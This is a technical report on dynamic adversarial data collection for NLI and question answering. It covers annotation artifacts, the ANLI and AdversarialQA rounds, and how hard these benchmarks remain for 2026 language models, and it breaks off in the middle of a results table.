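# Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection with Humans and Models in the Loop: Results and Lessons for Preference Data

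## How people and models collect adversarial data together

Adversarial data collection is a way of making datasets for machine learning, mostly for language tasks. People write examples while they see the predictions of an existing model, called the target model, and they earn a reward when the model gets a correctly labelled example wrong. In the dynamic version, the organisers retrain the target model on the new examples, and the writers then try to fool the retrained model. Each such cycle is called a round. The examples can be used to test other models or as training data meant to fix the faults the writers found. Much of the early work came from Facebook AI Research and a handful of universities between 2017 and 2021, and was a response to a problem with the datasets the field then relied on.

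### Shortcuts in crowd-written data

Those datasets came from crowdsourcing, in which researchers pay large numbers of people online to write and label examples. The problem was clear in natural language inference (NLI), where a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or leaves it open (neutral). For SNLI, a large NLI dataset from 2015, crowd workers received an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. MultiNLI (2018) extended the procedure to premises from many genres.

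One SNLI caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who talks to two men on a loading dock. A crowd worker asked to contradict it wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Adding a negation is a quick way to contradict a sentence, and so many workers did it that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of the contradiction label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, named such patterns annotation artifacts and measured them with what is now called a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that receives the hypothesis without the premise. If the hypotheses held no clues to the label, this classifier would do no better than always guessing the most common label, which gives 34.3% on SNLI and about 35% on MultiNLI. It reached 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test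 sets. The researchers traced part of the problem to the instructions, since the sample hypotheses in SNLI's guidelines contained the generic wording and the purpose clause ("to catch a stick") that workers repeated in thousands of hypotheses.

Such artifacts inflate scores. When Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set, the best of three full NLI models got 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly and 72.7% on the rest.

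Other shortcuts use both texts. A model can score well by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made of the same words, but it will then wrongly accept that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 examples in MultiNLI's training data where that assumption gives the right label and only 261 where it fails. They also built test sentences on which it and two related shortcuts fail. Four models with high MultiNLI scores, including BERT, a pretrained network that was state of the art at the time, scored below 10% in most of these cases, where chance is 50%. Adding similar sentences to the training data reduced the problem, which suggests that missing counterexamples caused much of it. McCoy and colleagues knew which shortcuts they were testing, whereas adversarial data collection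 relies on writers to find shortcuts that nobody has listed yet.

Models can still learn the negation artifact. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) puts "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" at the top of its list of features that a hypothesis-only model associates with contradiction. Using language models to write the data does not remove the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on machine-written NLI data.

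### Question answering and its two scores

The other recurring task in this research is extractive question answering, where a system receives a passage and a question and must answer with a stretch of the passage, called a span. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to write 107,785 such questions on Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer. For a passage on the weather, the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" has the answer "gravity".

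Two scores grade the answers, and both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. If P is the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that occur in the prediction, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For the reference "New York" and the prediction "New York City", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8, while the exact match score is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts, and the dataset's score is the average over questions. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and they disagreed mostly about how long a span to highlight.

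Systems soon did well on SQuAD but proved as fragile as the NLI models. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used a program to insert a distracting sentence into each passage without changing the right answer, and the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%.

### From contests to rounds

The practice of having people attack systems came from computer security. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016) describes a contest in which some teams write software to a specification, others find defects and prove them with test cases, and the builders then make repairs. In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) applied the building and breaking phases to language. Their breakers studied the systems' output on sample data, then made small changes to existing sentences. A breaker might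 pair "I love this movie!" with "I'm mad for this movie!", and the pair broke a sentiment classifier if the classifier got one sentence right and the other wrong. Each of the six sentiment systems was broken by between 24% and 29% of the pairs. The breakers also supplied the labels, some of which the organisers later found questionable, and the organisers recommended an outside check.

In the same year, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) added repeated rounds and bonus payments in *Mastering the Dungeon*. Thirty crowd workers per round taught a character in a text game to follow commands, and the interface told them when the previous round's model already handled an example. The bonus went to the workers whose examples, once added to the training data, produced the model that did best on everyone else's examples, rather than to those who fooled the previous model. Examples too hard to learn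 from therefore earned nothing. Most later projects dropped this idea and paid for model errors, which are much easier to measure.

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) used adversarial data collection to improve a classifier of offensive messages. Crowd workers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The researchers retrained the classifier after every 1,000 messages, and from the second round on, both the original classifier and the latest one had to mark a message as safe. The researchers also collected standard data with the same instructions but no classifier to fool. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the standard messages but in only 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of those from the three adversarial rounds, whose writers turned to negation and figures of speech. On adversarial test messages from all rounds,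 the classifier trained on adversarial data had an F1 of 67.6% for the offensive class, against 41.8% for the one trained on standard data. (F1 here combines precision and recall over messages instead of words.) On standard test messages, the classifier trained on adversarial data scored lower, 83.7% against 88.0%. Each test set had only 300 offensive messages, so the smaller gap in particular is uncertain. Much larger experiments later examined whether gains on adversarial inputs come at the expense of ordinary ones.

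### One cycle, step by step

In an invented example of an NLI round, a writer is asked for a hypothesis that contradicts this premise: "The Harwick ferry carried passengers every summer until 2009, when the council replaced it with a bridge. Only the rowing club has used the old landing since." The label here, contradiction, is assigned to the writer, as it was in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) let writers choose the label and asked for a balance of labels.

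The writer tries "The ferry never ran in summer." The target model immediately predicts contradiction, with 96% probability. That is correct, though possibly for a bad reason, because "never" alone suggests that label. So the writer drops the negation and borrows words from the premise: "Tourists still board the ferry at the old landing every July." The model now wrongly predicts entailment, giving it 61%, neutral 22% and contradiction 17%.

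In question answering, the writer composes a question and highlights the answer, and software compares the model's answer with the highlighted one. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) counted any word-overlap F1 above 40% as a win for the model. Under this rule, "New York City" is correct when the writer highlighted "New York", so writers cannot win just because the model's answer starts or ends at a slightly different word.

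The bonus has to depend on a check by other people, because the easiest way for a writer to disagree with a model is to be wrong. If our writer had submitted "The council replaced the ferry" as a contradiction, the model's correct answer of entailment would have looked like an error. Wallace and colleagues therefore paid the bonus only for examples that both fooled the model and passed verification. At least three other workers labelled each hypothesis without knowing the writer's label. If all three agreed, the example was kept; otherwise two more voted and four of the five had to agree. If three checkers label the July sentence a contradiction, the model's answer counts as a verified error. The check also removes some good data, since a valid example that is hard for people may fail it.

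The organisers then divide the round's examples into training, development and test sets. Nie and colleagues put only verified errors into the development and test sets, and they reserved some writers for the test set so that a model could not score better by having learned those writers' habits. Their training set also included examples that the target model had labelled correctly, so the sentence with "never" would go there. They then trained a new model on the old and new data together and used it as the target for the next round. If the retraining worked, borrowing words from the premise fools the new model less often, and the writers have to find other tactics.

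### The selection rule

What this procedure keeps can be stated in a line. The kept data are what writers produce, restricted to what the target model gets wrong. Write q(x, y) for the probability that writers produce the input x with the correct label y, and f(x) for the target model's prediction. The kept examples then follow the distribution

p(x, y) = q(x, y) · 1[f(x) ≠ y] / r,

where 1[f(x) ≠ y] is 1 when the model errs and 0 otherwise, and r, the total probability of an error under q, is the fooling rate. Suppose that a tenth of what writers produce turns on swapped subjects and objects, that the model errs on 80% of those examples, and that it errs on 5% of everything else. The fooling rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125, and swapped sentences make up 0.08 / 0.125 = 64% of the kept data. A rare construction has become the main subject of the dataset.

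An example enters the dataset only if a writer thinks of it and the model gets it wrong. The data therefore omit model failures that no writer thought of and common inputs that the model already handles. Writers who see the model's predictions change what they write, so the two conditions are not independent. The rule holds exactly for test sets made only of verified errors and for the questions in *Beat the AI*. Nie et al. and Wallace et al. also trained on examples that had not fooled the model, so the target model shaped their training data mainly through the writers' incentive to fool it.

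Standard data collection drops the requirement that a question fool the model. As Bartolo and colleagues pointed out, SQuAD is what adversarial collection would produce with a model that is always wrong, because the fooling rate would be 1 and every question would be kept.

Adversarial filtering applies the same restriction to an existing dataset, with no new writing. The AFLite algorithm, for example, discards examples that simple classifiers find easy. Gururangan and colleagues doubted filtering early on. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a new artifact that points away from contradiction. Easy examples also carry real knowledge, such as that a dog is an animal. Both objections apply to adversarial data collection, which also discards what a model finds easy. Unlike filtering, it has writers add material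 that no existing dataset contained, but only experiments can show how much this makes up for the loss.

Active learning is similar enough to adversarial data collection that the two are easy to confuse. In active learning, an algorithm picks the items from an unlabelled pool that would be most useful to label, often those the model is least certain about, and people label them. In adversarial data collection, people supply the inputs as well, and selection happens after the correct label is known. The difference matters most when the model is confidently wrong. If a model assigns 99% probability to a wrong label, an uncertainty criterion passes over the item, but a writer who finds it gets paid.

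Adversarial data collection can be static or dynamic. Static collection keeps the target model f fixed throughout, so a trick that works on the first day keeps working. Dynamic collection changes f after every round, which also changes the region that the rule selects.

### From wrong labels to preferred answers

*The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022) described the method as yielding data to train stronger models "by specifically targeting their current weaknesses". Developers of language models now do something similar with preference data. A person creates a preference label by reading two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one. A reward model is trained on many such labels to score answers, and the policy is the language model that developers train to give better answers, for instance ones that the reward model scores highly. In standard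 data collection, the prompts may come from users or from writers who pay no attention to the policy's faults. Developers can instead pick or generate prompts that the current policy answers badly, collect labels on its answers, train, and repeat. The policy then takes the place of the target model, and developers select prompts it answers badly instead of examples the target model gets wrong. Bad answers can be harder to identify reliably than wrong ones. Three checkers can settle whether a sentence contradicts a premise, but the judgement that an answer is bad often comes from a reward model with errors of its own, so a prompt can enter the data because that model undervalued a good answer.

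## Adversarial NLI: three rounds against improving models

Nie and colleagues applied the dynamic method to natural language inference on a much larger scale than the dialogue safety project. They ran three rounds, each against the strongest model they could train at the time, and published the roughly 169,000 examples they collected as Adversarial NLI (ANLI). They did this partly because benchmarks were quickly becoming too easy for new models. GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, soon needed a harder successor because BERT and similar models had done so well on it. A benchmark could stay difficult if researchers added a new round whenever models caught up.

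### The protocol and the price of an error

The writers were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each received a passage and an assigned label. If the model got the label right, the writer tried again with the same passage, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in rounds 2 and 3. Writers who fooled the model also explained why they thought it had failed. Pay rose as the rounds got harder, and writers earned a bonus for each verified model error.

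Two checkers labelled each hypothesis that had fooled the model. If both agreed with the writer, it counted as a verified error; if they split, a third checker broke the tie. If two checkers agreed on a label different from the writer's, their label replaced it, and the example could go only into the training data. The researchers threw out examples on which the checkers reached no agreement. This procedure assumes that a hypothesis has one right label, and Nie and colleagues noted that it was less clear how to apply the method when a model generates text.

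| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa ensemble | RoBERTa ensemble |
| Target's training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, round 1 | the same, plus round 2 |
| Passages | 2,080, Wikipedia | 2,694, Wikipedia | 6,002, several genres |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development / test examples | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,200 / 1,200 |
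| Apparent error rate, before checking | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Verified error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Tries, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) |
| Seconds per verified error, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) |

RoBERTa is a successor to BERT with the same basic design and much more pretraining, and FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that the researchers recast as NLI. Each ensemble contained several RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds. The interface picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not repeatedly exploit one model's quirks.

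In round 1 almost one example in five was a verified error, and in round 2 about one in twelve. Nie and colleagues reasonably took the fall as a sign of better models, but adversarial data was not the only cause, because between those rounds the researchers also changed the architecture and added FEVER to the training data along with the round 1 examples. Comparing rounds 2 and 3 gives a clearer view of the effect of adversarial data, since the target remained RoBERTa and the main addition to its training was the round 2 data. The round 3 passages, however, also included news, fiction, court and debate transcripts and how-to articles. As a control, the researchers again took 1,000 of the passages from Wikipedia. On those, the verified error rate was 6.92%, against 8.07% in round 2, and the median number of tries rose from four to five. The 45,460 training examples from round 2 had therefore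 removed about a seventh of the errors that writers could find in the same kind of text. On the other genres the rate was about 9%.

The published rates imply roughly 16,100 verified errors in total. The development and test sets contain only verified errors and use 6,400 of them, which leaves about 9,700 for the training set, or 6% of its 162,865 examples. Most of the other training examples are failed attempts to fool the model, which nobody checked.

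### Accuracy on old and new rounds

Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on growing amounts of this data and tested each version on all three rounds and on standard test data. They also trained XLNet, which has a different design and which writers never tried to fool. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. Always giving the same answer would score about 33% on any round. "Target" marks the model that writers were trying to fool in that round.

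| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 (target) | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| BERT | + round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| BERT | + rounds 1, 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| BERT | + rounds 1, 2, 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
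| RoBERTa | + round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 (target) | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa | + rounds 1, 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 (target) | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa | + rounds 1, 2, 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| XLNet | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, rounds 1, 2, 3 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 | 89.6 |

Training on all three rounds raised accuracy on all three. Over the combined test sets, RoBERTa went from 32.8% to 53.7% and BERT from 19.8% to 50.5%, though BERT started low because round 1 consists of its own errors. The extra data did not lower RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI or MultiNLI, and BERT lost only about a point on MultiNLI and less on SNLI. The researchers also reported the best published results on both standard datasets, but ANLI contributed only a few tenths of a point to them. Without it, RoBERTa already scored 92.7% on SNLI and 90.6% on MultiNLI.

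BERT is the better guide to whether data from one round help a model on the next, because the later rounds did not target it. It scored 28.8% on round 3 without any adversarial training data, 29.3% with round 1 data, 33.4% with data from rounds 1 and 2, and 46.1% once round 3's own training data were added. The round 3 test set has 1,200 examples, so each score is uncertain by nearly three points either way. The gain from round 1 data is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and the gain from adding round 2 data is modest, since it only brings BERT up to the level of guessing. Most of the total gain came from training data collected in the same round and by the same procedure as the test set.

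RoBERTa looks worse still. Its round 3 score fell from 22.4% to 22.0% to 20.4%, and did not rise until the training data included round 3. The test set distorts these scores because it holds only examples that fooled the RoBERTa ensemble trained on rounds 1 and 2. However much that training helped, the examples the ensemble got right would be missing. The verified error rate on Wikipedia passages fell from 8.07% to 6.92%, an improvement this test set cannot show. The target model scores above zero only because the table reports a single model, while the interface switched between several.

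Selection also lowers the scores of models related to the target. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, found a correlation of 0.70 between the predictions of the round 2 and round 3 RoBERTa models, so an example that fools one will often fool the other. Comparing XLNet with RoBERTa gives a sense of the size of the effect. With identical training data, XLNet trailed RoBERTa by six points on round 1 and by one or two on the standard sets, but beat it by two points on round 2 and four on round 3, which were both filtered against RoBERTa. BERT is a cleaner measure of transfer than RoBERTa but not a neutral one, since its below-chance start on round 3 suggests that it shared some of RoBERTa's weak spots.

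### Adversarial data or simply more data

ANLI added 163,000 training examples, and some of the improvement might have come from volume alone. To control for this, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on either the full SNLI and MultiNLI data, about 943,000 examples, or a mixture of the same size in which ANLI examples replaced some of that data. On the development sets of the three rounds, the model trained on the mixture scored 73.3%, 42.4% and 40.5%, while the model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI alone scored 48.0%, 24.8% and 31.1%. Their scores on SNLI and MultiNLI differed by no more than a tenth of a point. A comparison with smaller training sets gave similar results.

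The researchers concluded that adversarial data are more efficient per example than normally collected data. This holds on adversarial test sets. On standard test sets the two did equally well, which is still a respectable result for the adversarial data, since that model trained on a sixth less in-domain data. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of adversarial collection, because ANLI's passages are several sentences long and come from sources other than SNLI's image captions, and its writers had different instructions and pay. Separating these influences would take a randomized trial.

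More training data alone does not seem to be enough. Adding FEVER to RoBERTa's training data did not change its scores on rounds 2 and 3. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) reports that 600,000 extra pairs from MultiNLI and FEVER raised ANLI accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Nie and colleagues also trained models on equal amounts of verified errors and unverified examples. Training on the verified errors helped much more, and in the later rounds a model trained on the unverified examples did no better than chance. Verified errors make up only about 6% of the training set, but they may account for much of the benefit of training on it. At equal size, data from later rounds also helped more than data from earlier rounds.

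RoBERTa was also tested with and without ANLI in its training data on the NLI stress tests, which other researchers had generated by rule to probe particular weaknesses. Both versions were first tuned on each test's own development set. Adding ANLI raised the score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and on antonyms from 81.6% to 85.9%. The score barely changed on sentences with added negation, from 61.9% to 62.2%, and fell slightly on word overlap, where the premise and hypothesis share many words, from 67.9% to 67.4%. The researchers listed all four as areas where ANLI seemed particularly useful, but their RoBERTa results support this only for numerical reasoning and antonyms. More than 30% of the development examples in each of the first two rounds involved reasoning about numbers, so the model improved most on a skill that was common in its training data.

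Some writers contributed only to the test sets, so scores on their examples can show whether models had learned individual writers' habits. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 49.7% on the test-only writers and 53.7% overall, while XLNet scored 52.0% and 55.1%. Nie and colleagues called the differences negligible. But RoBERTa trained without any ANLI data had scored 33.7% on the test-only writers and 32.8% overall, so their examples were no harder to begin with. The gap of three to four points appeared only after training on the other writers' examples, as one would expect if a small part of the gain came from familiarity with those writers.

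### Guessing from the hypothesis alone

If adversarial writing removes annotation artifacts, a hypothesis-only baseline should score near chance on ANLI. RoBERTa, trained on all the data but shown only hypotheses, scored 71.4% on SNLI and 60.2% on MultiNLI. On the three ANLI rounds it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. This decline supports the method, though all three ANLI scores are still well above chance.

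With the premise available, RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% in rounds 1, 2 and 3. The premise added 24 points in round 1 but less than three in each of the later rounds. Nie and colleagues saw two possible explanations, that the test data were very hard or that the training data were bad. To test the second, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone. It reached 86.3% on MultiNLI, about the same as BERT trained on all of SNLI and MultiNLI, with less than a fifth as many examples. They therefore concluded that the tests were so hard that even the best models could do no better than a guess from the hypothesis.

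ANLI evidently does teach the task, but the researchers' explanation leaves out two things. First, ANLI has artifacts of its own. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on just SNLI and MultiNLI scored 32.2% on round 3, no better than chance. Adding ANLI to its training data raised the score to 42.8%, and that gain of nearly eleven points came entirely from patterns in how ANLI's hypotheses were worded. BERT gained about thirteen points on round 3 when it was trained on round 3 data, so part of its apparent progress against new attacks may have come from learning how that round's writers phrase things. Second, selection lowered the full RoBERTa's score more than the hypothesis-only model's, because the test set was made of examples that models of the full RoBERTa's own kind had gotten wrong. XLNet, which was given the premise, beat the hypothesis-only RoBERTa on round 3 by five and a half points.

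### How the attacks changed

The hypotheses that fooled BERT in 2019 often depended on numbers. One round 1 passage describes a German industrialist who was among the first to warn the Allies about the Holocaust, and the writer's hypothesis was that he was the only person to do so. By round 3, attacks included one based on a news report about a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost. The hypothesis was "The Lamppost was stationary", which any reader would accept, but the model predicted neutral.

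Nie and colleagues had an expert tag 500 development examples per round by the kinds of inference they required, with several tags allowed per example. For numerical reasoning in round 3, their table gives 10% and their text 17%. Williams and colleagues later tagged all 3,200 development examples with a finer scheme of 40 types, which took one linguist several hundred hours. A second expert tagged 200 of them, and the two agreed on 92% of the decisions about the broad categories. This report uses the later count, which gives 20.3% for numerical reasoning in round 3, closer to the 17%.

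On this count, numerical examples fell from 40.8% in round 1 to 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. Basic inferences, which in this scheme include synonyms, negation, "and" and "or", and comparisons, rose from 31.4% to 41.2% and then 50.2%. Reasoning from outside knowledge or plausibility was the most common type in every round, at about 60%. Examples that depend on working out who or what a word refers to, and those that use wordplay or unusual syntax, each stayed between a quarter and a third.

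The share of numerical examples halved in round 3 largely because the subject matter changed. Williams and colleagues suggested that retraining explained part of the decline, but they also found that genre mattered a great deal, because Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates. In their count, 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples involved numbers, against 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to articles and 3.5% for fiction. Rounds 1 and 2 contributed 2,000 Wikipedia examples and round 3 only 200. For the overall Wikipedia share to be 39.7%, about 80 of those 200 must have been numerical, or 40%, the same as in round 1. On Wikipedia text, then, writers were still fooling models with numbers as often as before.

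The same calculation for basic inferences gives about 42% for the round 3 Wikipedia examples, close to round 2 and well above round 1. The move towards synonyms and negation between rounds 1 and 2 therefore looks like a real response to a stronger target model, while the further rise in round 3 looks like an effect of genre. With only 200 examples, these shares could be off by about seven points.

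Retraining did help with numerical examples from earlier rounds. On those from round 2, that round's RoBERTa model gave the correct label an average probability of only 0.19, as expected, since writers wrote the examples to fool it. The model retrained for round 3 gave the correct label an average probability of 0.50, higher than for any other type of inference. Yet writers kept finding new numerical examples that fooled the retrained model, which is consistent with the small gains that each round's data brought on the next round.

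### The benchmark in 2026

In 2020, Williams and colleagues pointed out that even GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did little better than chance on ANLI, and they suggested that progress might require radically new ideas. Language models have since improved a good deal on it without any training aimed at the task. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models and reran the 2019 RoBERTa for comparison. Their ANLI scores are averages over the three rounds.

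| System | MultiNLI (%) | ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 |

Only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, and it was tested on a subset of 400 examples per task. The others had to answer with a single word, which lowers the scores of some models because they then lean heavily towards one label. The figures are therefore better read as a lower bound on what these models can do. The comparison included none of the leading 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best systems may have come close to the ceiling.

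That ceiling is below 100%. The original checkers agreed with the writer's label about 85% of the time, and some labels have gone out of date. A round 2 writer looked at a passage about a 2004 horror film and the 1978 film it remade, both called *Toolbox Murders*, and wrote that the film was both 41 and 15 years old. That was true in 2019, and the dataset still labels it as entailed, so a model that uses today's date is marked wrong. Grok's 77.9% therefore leaves little room for improvement.

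Round 3 is still the hardest for smaller models. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models from the Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 families on it and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The models scored between 45.5 and 61.5 without examples in the prompt, and between 50.4 and 66.8 with solved examples. The second range is slightly optimistic because it uses the best of several settings for each model. The later rounds are also still harder than the earlier ones. OLMo 3 32B, which was not involved in the collection, scored 74.0% on round 1, 61.1% on round 2 and 56.8% on round 3, after Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for its bias towards one answer.

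The same study looked for the shortcuts that ANLI was meant to avoid. It deleted every noun from the test examples, which leaves people with too little to go on in many cases, and measured what share of each model's above-chance accuracy survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance).

RoBERTa and the seven language models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. GPT-4o, for instance, kept 56% on MultiNLI and 26% on ANLI. Grok 4.7 was the exception, with 43% and 38%. A simple hypothesis-only classifier reached 54.3% on MultiNLI and 42% to 43% on the ANLI rounds. Both measures suggest that surface cues help models much less on ANLI than on MultiNLI, including models its writers could not have tested against, but that ANLI still contains some of these cues.

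Models could also score well on an old public dataset by memorising it. The OLMo models' pretraining data are open, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a closely related earlier version for exact overlaps. They found the premises of over 70% of the examples in rounds 1 and 2, as expected for text from Wikipedia, but only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses. Examples whose premises were found were no more resistant to the deletions than the rest. Nobody outside the companies can run this search for the closed models.

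Nie and colleagues intended the procedure to last, more than any fixed set of examples. Seven years after the first rounds, the fixed test sets are still in use and still show differences between models. A 27-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning for the task beats the RoBERTa trained on all three rounds by 19 points, an improvement that did not come from further rounds of ANLI.

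## Question answering against a weak, a medium and a strong model

In Adversarial NLI, the target model grew stronger each round, but the passages, training data and pay also changed, so comparing the three rounds cannot isolate the effect of a stronger target. Bartolo and colleagues came closer in question answering by running the same protocol three times on SQuAD's Wikipedia passages, each time against a different target. They published the combined results as AdversarialQA.

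The weak target was BiDAF, a recurrent network from 2017 without large-scale pretraining. The medium and strong targets were the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. All three were trained for question answering only on SQuAD and stayed fixed during collection, so this was static collection at three levels of difficulty. Each run produced 10,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test questions.

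Crowd workers earned $2 for a task of up to five questions, and the software kept a question only if the target model's F1 score was 40% or lower. Of the 1,386 workers who completed the training task, 752 qualified. Later, 99 workers lost their qualification and had all their questions removed because the researchers found too many bad questions in spot checks. The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents for each of the 36,000 questions.

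### What a stronger target does to the questions

| | SQuAD | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's F1 on SQuAD | no target | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Attempts that beat the target | | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Mean minutes per task | | 9.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Questions other people could answer | | 87.95% | 85.41% | 82.63% |
| Human F1 on the test questions | | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
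| Longest word sequence shared with passage | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Answer length in words | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The win rates count every question that the target got wrong, even if the writer's own answer was bad. To check the development and test questions, Bartolo and colleagues had at least three other people highlight an answer to each, and kept a question if at least one of them matched the writer. The share that passed fell as the target got stronger. If those shares held for all the questions, the rates of verified errors would be nearer 52%, 40% and 36% for the weak, medium and strong targets. The training questions were not checked, so perhaps one in eight of those written against BiDAF, and one in six of those written against RoBERTa, has an answer that no checker would have given.

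The questions kept against stronger models were also harder for people. Human F1, which compares one randomly chosen checker's answer with the writer's, falls by about five points from the weakest target model to the strongest.

Most of the change in the questions, compared with SQuAD, appeared with BiDAF, the weakest model. The researchers labelled 100 development questions from each dataset by the kind of reading they required. The passage gave the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF. The instructions may have contributed, because the interface told writers to avoid words from the paragraph. Writers paraphrased more, and they increasingly used facts from outside the passage or combined several sentences. "Which musician was featured in the film Stormy Monday?" is easy for a reader who knows that Sting,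 one of four cast members in the passage, is a musician. Another writer, given a paragraph on organic chemistry, asked "What letter does the abbreviation for acid anhydrides both begin and end in?" The three sets written against the models have more "which", "where" and "why" questions than SQuAD, fewer "when" and "how" questions, and fewer answers that are dates, names or numbers.

Some tactics stopped working against better models. Comparison questions, such as which of two people won an election earlier, made up 11% of the sample written against BiDAF, but 1% of the sample written against BERT and 3% of the sample written against RoBERTa.

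Models have since become harder to beat. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) attributes this to the models' greater knowledge and to their opacity, which makes it hard for writers to guess where a model will fail.

### The same architecture with another random seed

A question entered AdversarialQA because one particular trained copy of a model got it wrong. To find out how much depended on that copy, Bartolo and colleagues trained each model ten more times on the same data, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the examples. Each original copy scored zero on exact match, by construction, on the test questions it had got wrong. On the same questions, the new copies of BiDAF averaged 11.6%, those of BERT 18.9% and those of RoBERTa 16.1%. Their F1 scores were 21.3%, 29.4% and 26.7%, compared with between 5% and 6% for the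 originals.

A copy of the model retrained with a different seed answers between a ninth and a fifth of the questions without having learned anything new. Any gain from adversarial training has to be measured from these scores, since a rise from zero to 16% may come only from the change of seed. The researchers suggested using ensembles as targets, as Nie and colleagues did in their later rounds.

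The same problem affects newer benchmarks. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that models still score above zero on its expert-written questions, even though the organisers screened the questions against leading language models. The paper attributes this to randomness in how models generate answers, and warns against treating small changes near zero as progress.

### Training set against test set

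Bartolo and colleagues then trained fresh copies of all three models on each set of 10,000 questions and tested every combination. For comparison they used 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. They also tested on two outside datasets, keeping only questions in SQuAD's format. DROP requires operations such as comparing and sorting, and its question writers also had to beat BiDAF. Natural Questions consists of real search queries, collected without a target model. The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten runs. Scores usually differed by a point or two between runs.

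| Model | Trained on questions from | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | SQuAD | 54.3 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 38.7 |
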